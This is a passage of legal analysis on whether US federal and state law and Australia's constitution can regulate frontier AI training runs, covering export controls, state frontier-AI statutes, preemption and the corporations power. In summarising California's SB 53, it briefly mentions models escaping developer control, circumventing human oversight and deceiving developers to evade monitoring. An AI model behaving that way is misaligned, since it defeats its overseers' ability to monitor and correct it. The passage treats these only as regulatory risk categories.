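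The harder legal question was whether somebody who types a prompt and receives an answer, without ever seeing the weights or source code, has received an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau took the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the Bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and this suggests that the Bureau did not already have that power.

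One argument for the government is that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers for distillation, so access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves qualify as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But that would support controlling only dangerous answers, whereas the letter covered the whole model. Overall, the government's case seems reasonable for weights but rather weak for access.

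Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

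No court ruled on these questions before the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's statutory authority. The suit faced an extra obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which made most of the relief it sought unnecessary.

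Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for certain trusted partners and its own foreign staff. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted by Spencer Fane.

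During those 18 days, Anthropic's American and permanent-resident staff could still have started a larger training run, or used Mythos to help design its successor, without asking anyone's permission. The letter's coverage of "in-country" transfers did not prevent this, because in export law that phrase refers to a change of user or use within a foreign country. The letter affected development mainly by cutting off foreign employees' access to the models. Extending such a rule to weights still in training could badly disrupt any laboratory that relies on foreign researchers, but a laboratory without them could ignore it, however dangerous its model.

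### Voluntary reviews and the charge of hidden licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still under development met the threshold, then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of AI models.

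The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June letter the preclearance regime that the order disclaimed. That fairly describes what happened to Anthropic, but it reads too much into the order. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 itself authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including those under the export law that Lutnick relied on. A standard closing clause also prevents Anthropic from enforcing the order in court.

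On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration approved the launch in July. Officials seem to have needed no statute, because OpenAI agreed.

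The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the Anthropic controls turned such requests into implicit threats. It also objects that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but refused to publish it. The argument about threats is persuasive for releases, because Lutnick's letter of 30 June left the threat in place and any sensible competitor would have noticed. The evidence about OpenAI's motives is circumstantial, though. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May, before any export order, to let officials examine models ahead of release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Even on the think tank's account, officials did not decide who could train a model, only who could use a finished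 one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here just means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The six companies that signed made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

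An auditor inside a company might see training that no federal agency can currently demand to inspect. No statute backs the Accord, so the government can't fine a company for ignoring it. The FTC might be able to act if a company told customers about audits that never took place. That would make the Accord slightly more enforceable than it looks, but only against companies that have customers.

### Could an old statute support a licence to train?

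If an administration cited one of these older statutes as authority to require a licence for training any frontier model, developers would sue and invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to grant a power of this size in clear words.

Courts are most suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law, or when Congress has considered granting the power but has not done so. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped health officials from using a 1944 law on contagious diseases to halt evictions across much of the country. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal.

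Under most of these statutes, the government would lose even without the major questions doctrine. Training a model in the United States is not an export, and it need not involve foreign property or deceive a consumer. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act authorises only demands for information. The three justices in *Learning Resources* who did not rely on the doctrine still found no power to impose tariffs, and they would probably find no power to require a training licence under any of these laws either.

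Title I of the Defense Production Act is the government's best candidate for a power over training. It lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. Read literally, those words might let a president forbid data centres to train frontier models without an allocation. But the president may control the civilian market in a material only if it is scarce, essential to defence and not otherwise obtainable without serious disruption. Advanced chips might meet that test in a real shortage. A permanent safety licensing requirement would use a law about supplying the armed forces for a quite different purpose, which is the sort of novel use that the major questions doctrine is meant to restrain.

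Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 could in theory go further and stop a training run. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president close or seize certain electronic devices, which Bullock and colleagues think might include computers. They also think the government is unlikely to use this power. To do so, the president would have to apply a law about radio stations to data centres, and would need both a real emergency and a sympathetic court.

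The government's best reply would be to invoke national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the Supreme Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that field or in foreign policy, where Congress tends to give presidents broad discretion. *Learning Resources* did not settle the question, because only three justices applied the doctrine to that emergency law, and three others, including Kavanaugh, would have upheld the tariffs. An order like the one against Anthropic might therefore survive. Congress clearly gave the Commerce Department power to license exports, and the dispute is only about what counts as an export. A requirement to get a licence before training a model would be much less likely to survive.

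### A statute that licensed development

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has the kind of clear wording that such a system would need. In 1946 Congress had made nuclear technology a government monopoly. The 1954 Act opened it to private companies, but forbade anyone in the United States to manufacture, possess or use a nuclear reactor without a licence. This applies even if nothing is sold, so a university that builds a small research reactor needs a licence too, although the Act requires the regulator to impose only the minimum regulation necessary on research reactors.

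The regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traditionally grants permission twice, first to build a reactor and then to operate it. Mark and Scher treat this as one template for regulating AI. The equivalent would be one approval to start a training run and another to use the finished model, even in-house. Such a law would cover all four developers, including the internal user, whose model would never be released.

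The Atomic Energy Act works partly because reactors need uranium or plutonium, which are rare and easy to define. Advanced chips are harder to control this way because software companies and universities already own large numbers of them for other work. The Commission also could not apply the existing Act to AI training in general, because the Act's definitions concern nuclear materials and equipment. The Act's secrecy rules on weapons data might apply to a model that revealed bomb designs, but restricting information raises free speech problems.

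The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes two bills introduced shortly beforehand, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. A power to restrict deployment would give the Commerce Department's June action a firmer legal basis. It would cover training runs only if Congress also included training in the statute, as it included the manufacture and possession of reactors in the Atomic Energy Act.

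## The United States: state laws on frontier developers and their limits

State legislatures do not need a power listed in the federal Constitution to regulate a training run. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. Such laws are still invalid if they breach the Constitution, and Congress can displace them.

### Duties that begin before release

All three states' laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The institute, a centre-right think tank, considers this the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before training a model.

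California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the text reproduced by AGORA, catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The risk can come from "development, storage, use, or deployment", so the definition doesn't depend on release.

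The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house. It must also explain how the company assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must send a summary of any such assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

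SB 53 requires a company to describe its own approach to internal risk and then follow it. The law doesn't prescribe a test for that risk, and it gives no official the power to reject a weak framework. A company that breaks its own rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Bad publicity probably deters large developers more than the penalty does.

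Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That could easily happen before release, but the reporting duty may not apply throughout training. A person becomes a frontier developer by starting a large enough run, while the duty concerns a "frontier model", which SB 53 defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a run will only just exceed this threshold, the model crosses it near the end, so a developer could argue that a deception halfway through did not involve a frontier model and did not have to be reported. A court might well reject this argument, because SB 53 provides for a liberal interpretation.

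The whistleblower rules in SB 53 avoid this difficulty by referring to foundation models, with no minimum amount of computation. Once a frontier developer has started a training run, it may not punish employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law than the original was but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, so New York may be able to add detail to the law without another vote in the legislature. The legislature originally included independent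 audits, but negotiators removed them after heavy lobbying by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, these developers must have a framework like California's and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow it. From January 2027, under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

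This is a company registration, although it sounds like a licence to train. The statement lists the developer's owners, offices and contacts, and the section requires no information about the model's capabilities or safety. A company that doesn't file risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, which would come to $58,000 for the 58-day run described earlier.

The seller would owe all these duties if its revenue were high enough. The internal user would too, except for the public report that developers must publish when they release a model. Its revenue from other products counts, and it would have to tell California about risks from a model it uses only internally.

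The volunteers have no revenue, so they would have only the lighter duties, and both California and Illinois reserve their main penalties for large developers. The Illinois law probably doesn't cover a state university, because its definition of "person" is a list ending in "any other nongovernmental organization". California's SB 53 doesn't define "person". If the term includes public universities, tuition fees and research grants could easily give one enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer.

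The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. It therefore covers a Texas company that sells access to New Yorkers, but not one that uses its model only internally and has all its staff and machines in Texas. SB 53 has no similar clause, but courts normally presume that California statutes don't govern conduct entirely outside the state.

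### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution has no express rule on how far states may affect interstate commerce when Congress has not acted, but the Supreme Court has long inferred a limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

The dormant Commerce Clause mainly restricts protectionism, so a state law that favours local businesses over competitors from other states is almost always invalid. The frontier laws are unlikely to be invalid on this ground because they apply the same rules to local and outside developers, and California's laws fall most heavily on its own companies.

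A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order that required a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state instead of at its existing plant just across the border in California. The grower would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new packing plant, mainly so that the boxes could carry Arizona's name.

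Some older decisions also seemed to forbid states from controlling business outside their borders. Pork producers relied on these decisions in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to challenge California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California imports almost all its pork, so the law mostly affected farms in other states. The producers accepted that the law did not discriminate against them, but argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control conduct in other states.

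All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, interpreted the older cases as concerning protectionism, mainly laws that tied a seller's local prices to its prices in other states. He observed that many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere. The Court left room for challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state, as the Illinois takeover law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) could have done. A New York law on training in Texas for use only in Texas would be open to that objection. If the model is on sale in New York, the state has a good defence under *Ross*.

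The justices disagreed much more about *Pike*. Five of them thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, but the producers still lost. One of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought that judges had no way to weigh economic costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. The benefits of a frontier law are fewer deaths and less damage to property, which courts are more used to weighing against money. A court might therefore weigh the costs and benefits of a very expensive state rule on training, as the Supreme Court declined to do for the pork producers, although the state's interest would also be weightier than it was in that case.

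### One model for fifty states

Kevin Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, argues that the pork case does not protect state rules on training. A farmer can build new pens for only the pigs sold in California, but a laboratory can't afford to train a separate frontier model for California, let alone one for each of the fifty states. If California changes how a company trains its model, people in every other state get the changed model too, or wait longer for it, though they had no vote on California's law. Frazier concludes that only the national government should regulate development and that states should regulate use within their borders.

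He is right about the economics. A training run takes months and may cost a billion dollars, far more time and money than a pig pen requires. But the pork producers made a similar argument. They told the Court that meat from one pig goes to buyers in many states, and that keeping Californian pork separate throughout the supply chain would cost so much that many farms would have to convert entirely. This persuaded several justices that the burden was substantial, though it persuaded none of them to restore a general rule against effects in other states. The difficulty of training two models is therefore good evidence of a burden under *Pike*, but it doesn't settle the case.

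Frazier also argues that the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons puts frontier models exclusively under national authority, and that Congress's silence can't invite states to act. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, likewise argue that congressional inaction gives states no authority to fill the gap with sweeping laws. But states already had authority to regulate and don't need Congress's inaction to give it to them. A subject's national importance doesn't usually remove that authority either. The states lost control over the safety of nuclear reactors because Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, and even then the Supreme Court, in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), let California block new plants on economic grounds.

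The greater weakness in Frazier's argument is that the three existing laws let a company train one model and publish one framework everywhere. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves the public to judge them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws. Frazier himself would let states "specify disclosure obligations in specific contexts".

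Disclosure can still influence training. A company that promises in its framework to stop a run if certain dangers appear is legally required to keep that promise. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Perault and Ramaswamy also object to the administrative cost of bills in California and New York. For companies with revenues above $500 million, the cost of writing reports is unlikely to be "clearly excessive" if the reports have any real safety value.

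Frazier's argument would be much stronger against a state that dictated the training data or required a particular method of fine-tuning, and strongest if two states made contradictory demands. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required lorries to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver crossing between them had to stop and change the mudguards. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. A developer facing two incompatible training rules would have a better case than the lorry companies did, because it couldn't change the model at the state line.

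### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*). It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order aimed for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

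An executive order can't displace a state statute by itself. A conflict with an existing federal statute would be hard to find, and a constitutional challenge would have to overcome *Ross*. Companies could separately argue that forced disclosure violates free speech.

The administration's complaints about bias and ideology fit other state laws better than the three frontier laws, which don't tell developers what their models should say. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal that singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement.

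Congress, unlike the president, could preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate defeated it in July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A second attempt also failed (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House issued a legislative framework that called for preempting state laws on "AI development".

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would also have imposed federal duties on developers. Large developers would have had to publish a framework covering catastrophic risk,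 the security of model weights, and decisions about internal use as well as release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They would also have had to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

The draft met opposition from several directions. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

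Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. That would be a clear statutory power to halt a training run. The think tank says the bill would preempt new state laws on matters such as audits and incident reports, so the three existing laws would apparently survive.

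The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Members of the next Congress seem keener on regulation, but any bill would still have to avoid or survive a presidential veto (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

### What a gap would look like

Supporters of preemption reasonably complain about duplication. A developer may soon have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. But Congress could remove much of this duplication without banning state laws. California lets its Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and Illinois has a similar provision for its whole law if the federal rule includes comparable audits.

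If Congress preempted state laws on development and put nothing in their place, the internal user's training would escape almost all AI-specific regulation. Its quarterly summaries to California would stop. The FTC and export controls would probably not fill the gap. Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, states could still enforce consumer protection and general laws, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Those laws mostly deal with harm from systems already in use.

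A weak federal duty could leave a smaller gap of the same kind. For example, if the federal rule required a framework but no audit, Illinois might lose its audit requirement without a federal one to replace it. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that Congress should preempt state frontier laws only if the federal system meets certain minimum conditions, and then only on the function that the federal system takes over. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Obernolte-Trahan draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. This judgement seems fair, since three years is a long time in this field and SB 53 is only a little over a year old.

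The meaning of "development" would also be open to dispute. Internal use is deployment under the definition adopted at the start, so California might argue that it could keep its internal-use duties. A company would reply that its staff were using the model to build the next one, so the duties targeted development. A state also could not safely avoid the bar by regulating sales instead. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouse operations displaced California's ban on slaughterhouses selling meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court reasoned that any state could otherwise avoid preemption by rewriting a production rule as a rule on sales.

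### Whether a moratorium commandeers the states

Opponents of the 2025 moratorium argued that it was unconstitutional because Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court bases this rule, known as the anticommandeering doctrine, on the Tenth Amendment. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it held that Congress could not force states to regulate radioactive waste according to federal instructions. *Printz v. United States* (1997) stopped Congress from making local police carry out background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, although Congress could have banned the betting itself.

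The House's 2025 text provided that "no State" could enforce its AI laws, which looks like such an order. Jared Riggs argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that the law's effect matters, not its wording. The Airline Deregulation Act also says that states may not enact or enforce certain laws, and the Court in *Murphy* accepted it because its effect was to give airlines a federal right to operate free of those laws. An AI moratorium could similarly give developers a right against state regulation.

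Some critics reply that *Murphy* describes preemption as resting on a federal law that regulates private conduct, so Congress must impose its own duties before it can displace state ones. Riggs answers that the Court also treats the grant of a right as enough, and that rights need no regulatory scheme. The dormant Commerce Clause strikes down state laws even where there is no federal scheme, and Congress can surely do the same by statute. He thinks broad preemption without federal standards would be lawful but a bad idea.

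A moratorium that stopped only new laws would be a little harder to defend. If California had banned students from using AI to write essays before the cut-off date and Montana tried to do so afterwards, only California's ban would apply. It would then be hard to name any conduct that all Americans have a federal right to engage in. Riggs answers that the right is not to be subject to state AI laws passed after that date.

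The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is a useful precedent for this. It stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access but for years let some of them keep existing ones. However, the Act predates *Murphy* by two decades, and courts could still read that decision more strictly than Riggs does. He suggests that Congress reduce the risk by making people immune from civil liability under the relevant state laws, so that the statute is addressed to developers and users instead of state legislatures. Like any federal law, a moratorium would also depend on Congress's power over the activity itself.

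## Australia: powers over corporations, trade and communications

Australia's federal parliament could regulate most frontier training runs without proving any link to trade between the states, because the constitution gives it power over companies, which carry out nearly all frontier training. This power is less useful against developers that are not companies. Parliament has not yet passed a law requiring permission to train a model.

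### When a law is "with respect to" a subject

Section 51 of the constitution lets Parliament make laws "with respect to" the subjects it lists. To decide whether a law qualifies, the High Court, Australia's highest court, looks at the rights, duties and powers that the law creates or changes, and asks whether they have a sufficient connection with a listed subject. Most connections are close enough. In the *Melbourne Corporation* case (1947), Justice Owen Dixon described the kind that fails as insubstantial, tenuous or distant.

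Under most heads of power, Parliament's motive is irrelevant, and one law can concern two subjects at once. In *Murphyores v Commonwealth* (1976), companies mining mineral sands on Fraser Island, off Queensland, needed federal permission to export them. The government wanted to consider the mining's damage to the island, although no head of power mentions the environment. The High Court allowed this because a control on exports is a law about overseas trade, whatever the reason for it. Parliament could likewise forbid a developer from selling foreigners access to a model because of how the developer trained it.

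Australia's High Court is stricter than American courts about the facts on which a power depends. It decides for itself whether those facts exist, rather than asking only whether Parliament had a rational basis for believing they do. Long findings about the dangers of AI would therefore do little to save a doubtful statute. This hardly matters under the corporations power, because the main fact to prove is what kind of body the developer is.

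### From concrete pipes to a dam

Section 51(xx) lets the federal Parliament make laws about foreign corporations, and about trading or financial corporations formed in Australia. For about sixty years this power was almost useless. In *Huddart Parker v Moorehead* (1909), the High Court struck down federal competition rules for companies trading within a single state, because it assumed that the constitution implicitly reserved local trade for the states. The Court abandoned that assumption in the *Engineers' Case* (1920), but did not overrule *Huddart Parker* until 1971.

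The case note *Strickland v. Rocla Concrete Pipes Ltd and Others* records that prosecutors charged three companies over an agreement that came under the Trade Practices Act, and that the Commonwealth Industrial Court dismissed the charges. On appeal, the High Court overruled *Huddart Parker* and held that Parliament could regulate the trading activities of trading corporations, even inside one state. The prosecution still failed, because Parliament had drafted the Act to cover restrictive agreements of every kind, whoever made them, and the Court could not narrow it to the part within Parliament's power. A law that forbade "any person" to train a large model would run the same risk.

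The *Tasmanian Dam Case* (1983) extended the power to work that comes before trade. In 1978 Tasmania's government-owned Hydro-Electric Commission proposed a large dam in the state's south-west, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Tasmanian Dam Case*. Bob Hawke promised in opposition to stop it. After he took office, Parliament passed a 1983 act prohibiting the work, but Tasmania kept building, according to the Australian Constitution Centre's *The Constitution saves the Franklin River*. The High Court ruled four to three for the federal government, partly because the act carried out a treaty.

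The same four justices also relied on the corporations power, since the Commission traded in electricity (Hull, *Major Cases 2*). One provision of the act forbade a trading corporation to dig or build on the site "for the purposes of its trading activities". Digging foundations is not trade, and the Commission would not have sold any electricity from the dam for years. The justices thought it was enough that the Commission was digging in order to trade later. Training a model for sale fits this reasoning very well.

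After the High Court's 1983 decision in the Tasmanian Dam case, it was still doubtful whether Parliament's power over corporations would cover in-house training of AI models. Three of the four majority judges would have let Parliament regulate anything a trading corporation did. The fourth, Justice Gerard Brennan, left the question open because he did not need to decide it.

### Work Choices

The High Court answered this question in the *Work Choices* case (2006). John Howard's government wanted a national employment law, but the constitution contains no general power over industrial matters, so it had to rely on the corporations power (George Williams, *Canberra unlimited?*, 2006). Five states and two union bodies challenged the resulting act, arguing that the power covered only a company's "external relationships", which did not include relations with its own staff. The court rejected this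 limit by five to two (High Court of Australia, summary of *State of New South Wales v Commonwealth of Australia*, 2006).

A federal law on training therefore doesn't have to involve a sale, a customer or an effect on any market. The power covers what a trading corporation does with its own machines for its own staff, as well as what it sells. The majority adopted Justice Mary Gaudron's 2000 description of the power, which covers a corporation's activities, functions, relationships and business. Her description also covers the conduct of its employees and shareholders, and of outsiders who can affect its business. Parliament could therefore impose duties on directors and engineers personally.

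The majority also held that a law is valid if it singles out trading, financial or foreign corporations as the ones that must obey it, even if it does not concern anything distinctive about companies. A section barring these corporations from beginning a training run above 10²⁶ operations without a licence would almost certainly be valid. A law with the same effect is much harder to draft in the United States.

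In the *Incorporation Case* (1990), the High Court held that the corporations power applies only to corporations that already exist, so Parliament could not use it to make an informal group of developers form a company. A law made under the power must also regulate corporations. In *Williams v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2014), the Court held that a law authorising federal payments for school chaplains did not count as a law about trading corporations just because some recipients might be trading corporations.

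Justices Michael Kirby and Ian Callinan, who dissented in *Work Choices*, feared that the ruling would let the federal parliament take over much of what the states do. Their concern was reasonable, because companies now run schools, hospitals and prisons. But federal employment law has depended on the decision for twenty years, and the Court would cause great disruption if it retreated from it.

### Which bodies count

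Lawyers call the bodies within section 51(xx) "constitutional corporations". They include foreign corporations, which are those formed outside Australia, whether or not they trade. An incorporated American charity therefore counts, as does OpenAI. Parliament can also legislate for conduct abroad, though an Australian regulator would struggle to enforce such a law against a developer with no staff, assets or customers in the country.

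An Australian body is a trading corporation if trade makes up a substantial part of what it does, even if trade is not its main purpose. In *Adamson's Case* (1979), the High Court held that football clubs qualified because of the money they made from the game, although they existed to promote football. If a company has not started business, judges can look at the purposes in its founding documents, as the Court did in *Fencott v Muller* (1983).

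State ownership does not put a corporation beyond the corporations power, as the Hydro-Electric Commission's case showed. Queensland later tried to avoid the power by setting up a rail authority under an act that declared it not to be a body corporate. The authority supplied labour to a related state-owned railway company. In the *Queensland Rail* case (2015), the High Court held that the authority was still a trading corporation.

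That ruling would also help Parliament regulate a corporate group that moved its training into a separate research company with no outside customers. If the research company charged its parent for the work, it would probably be trading. If the parent just gave it money, whether it was trading would be less clear, but Parliament could avoid the problem by putting the duty on the parent.

Universities usually count as trading corporations. In *Quickenden v O'Connor* (2001), the Full Federal Court held that the University of Western Australia was one because it had substantial commercial activities alongside its teaching and research. The High Court has not ruled directly on whether a university is a trading corporation. The result depends on each institution's accounts, but most large Australian universities earn a good deal from commercial activity.

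The corporations power does not cover some non-profits. In 2008 Western Australia's Court of Appeal held that the state's Aboriginal Legal Service, which used government money to give free legal help, was not a trading corporation. An Australian laboratory that lived on donations and gave away its model weights could make the same argument. But if its endowment were large enough, it might be a financial corporation, which the power also covers. In 1982 the High Court held that a public servants' pension board was a financial corporation because of the scale of its investments and lending.

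Individuals, partnerships and unincorporated groups are not corporations. A rich individual or an investment partnership could pay for a frontier training run, although most people who spend hundreds of millions of dollars prefer the limited liability of a company. Parliament could hinder them by forbidding constitutional corporations to rent them the computers.

### The trade power and the making of things

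Section 51(i) gives Parliament power over trade and commerce with other countries and among the states. Its wording resembles that of the American Commerce Clause, but the High Court has read it much more narrowly and still treats manufacture as separate from trade.

*Grannall v Marrickville Margarine* (1955) is the usual authority for distinguishing production from trade. A Sydney company was facing prosecution under state licensing rules for making table margarine. It argued that section 92 of the constitution, which guarantees free trade between the states, protected it because it sold much of its margarine in other states. The Court held that making the margarine came before the interstate trade and was not part of it. The ruling concerned section 92, not the trade power, but the distinction applies to both.

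The trade power can cover production that is closely enough tied to export. In *O'Sullivan v Noarlunga Meat* (1954), a company slaughtered animals for export at premises registered under federal regulations, but without the licence that South Australian law required. The six judges divided equally, and Chief Justice Dixon's side prevailed. Justice Wilfred Fullagar reasoned that Parliament could control the slaughter because the conditions of slaughter affected the quality of the exported meat, and because slaughter for export was from the beginning a distinct operation.

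A developer that sells access abroad resembles the meat exporter in that flaws from training directly reach the foreign customer. But a single model usually serves both Australians and foreigners, so nothing distinguishes its training as work for export. The Court has not considered such a product. The trade power provides almost no basis for regulating the training of a model that its developer uses only internally.

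Parliament also cannot rely on the combined economic effects of local activities, as Congress could when it regulated Filburn's wheat. In *Airlines of NSW v New South Wales (No 2)* (1965), the High Court let Parliament impose safety rules on flights within one state because those flights shared the air with interstate and international ones. In 1976, a majority of the Court rejected the argument that the trade power let a federal airline carry passengers between two towns in Western Australia merely because this made a longer route profitable.

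Australian law is therefore nearly the reverse of American law on this point. Under the Australian trade power, a rule on local conduct can rest on physical danger to interstate trade, but usually not on an economic link to it. A government might argue that a model under training could break into networks that carry interstate trade. That argument is untested, and it is weaker than the argument for regulating local aircraft, which share the sky with interstate aircraft every day.

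### The communications power

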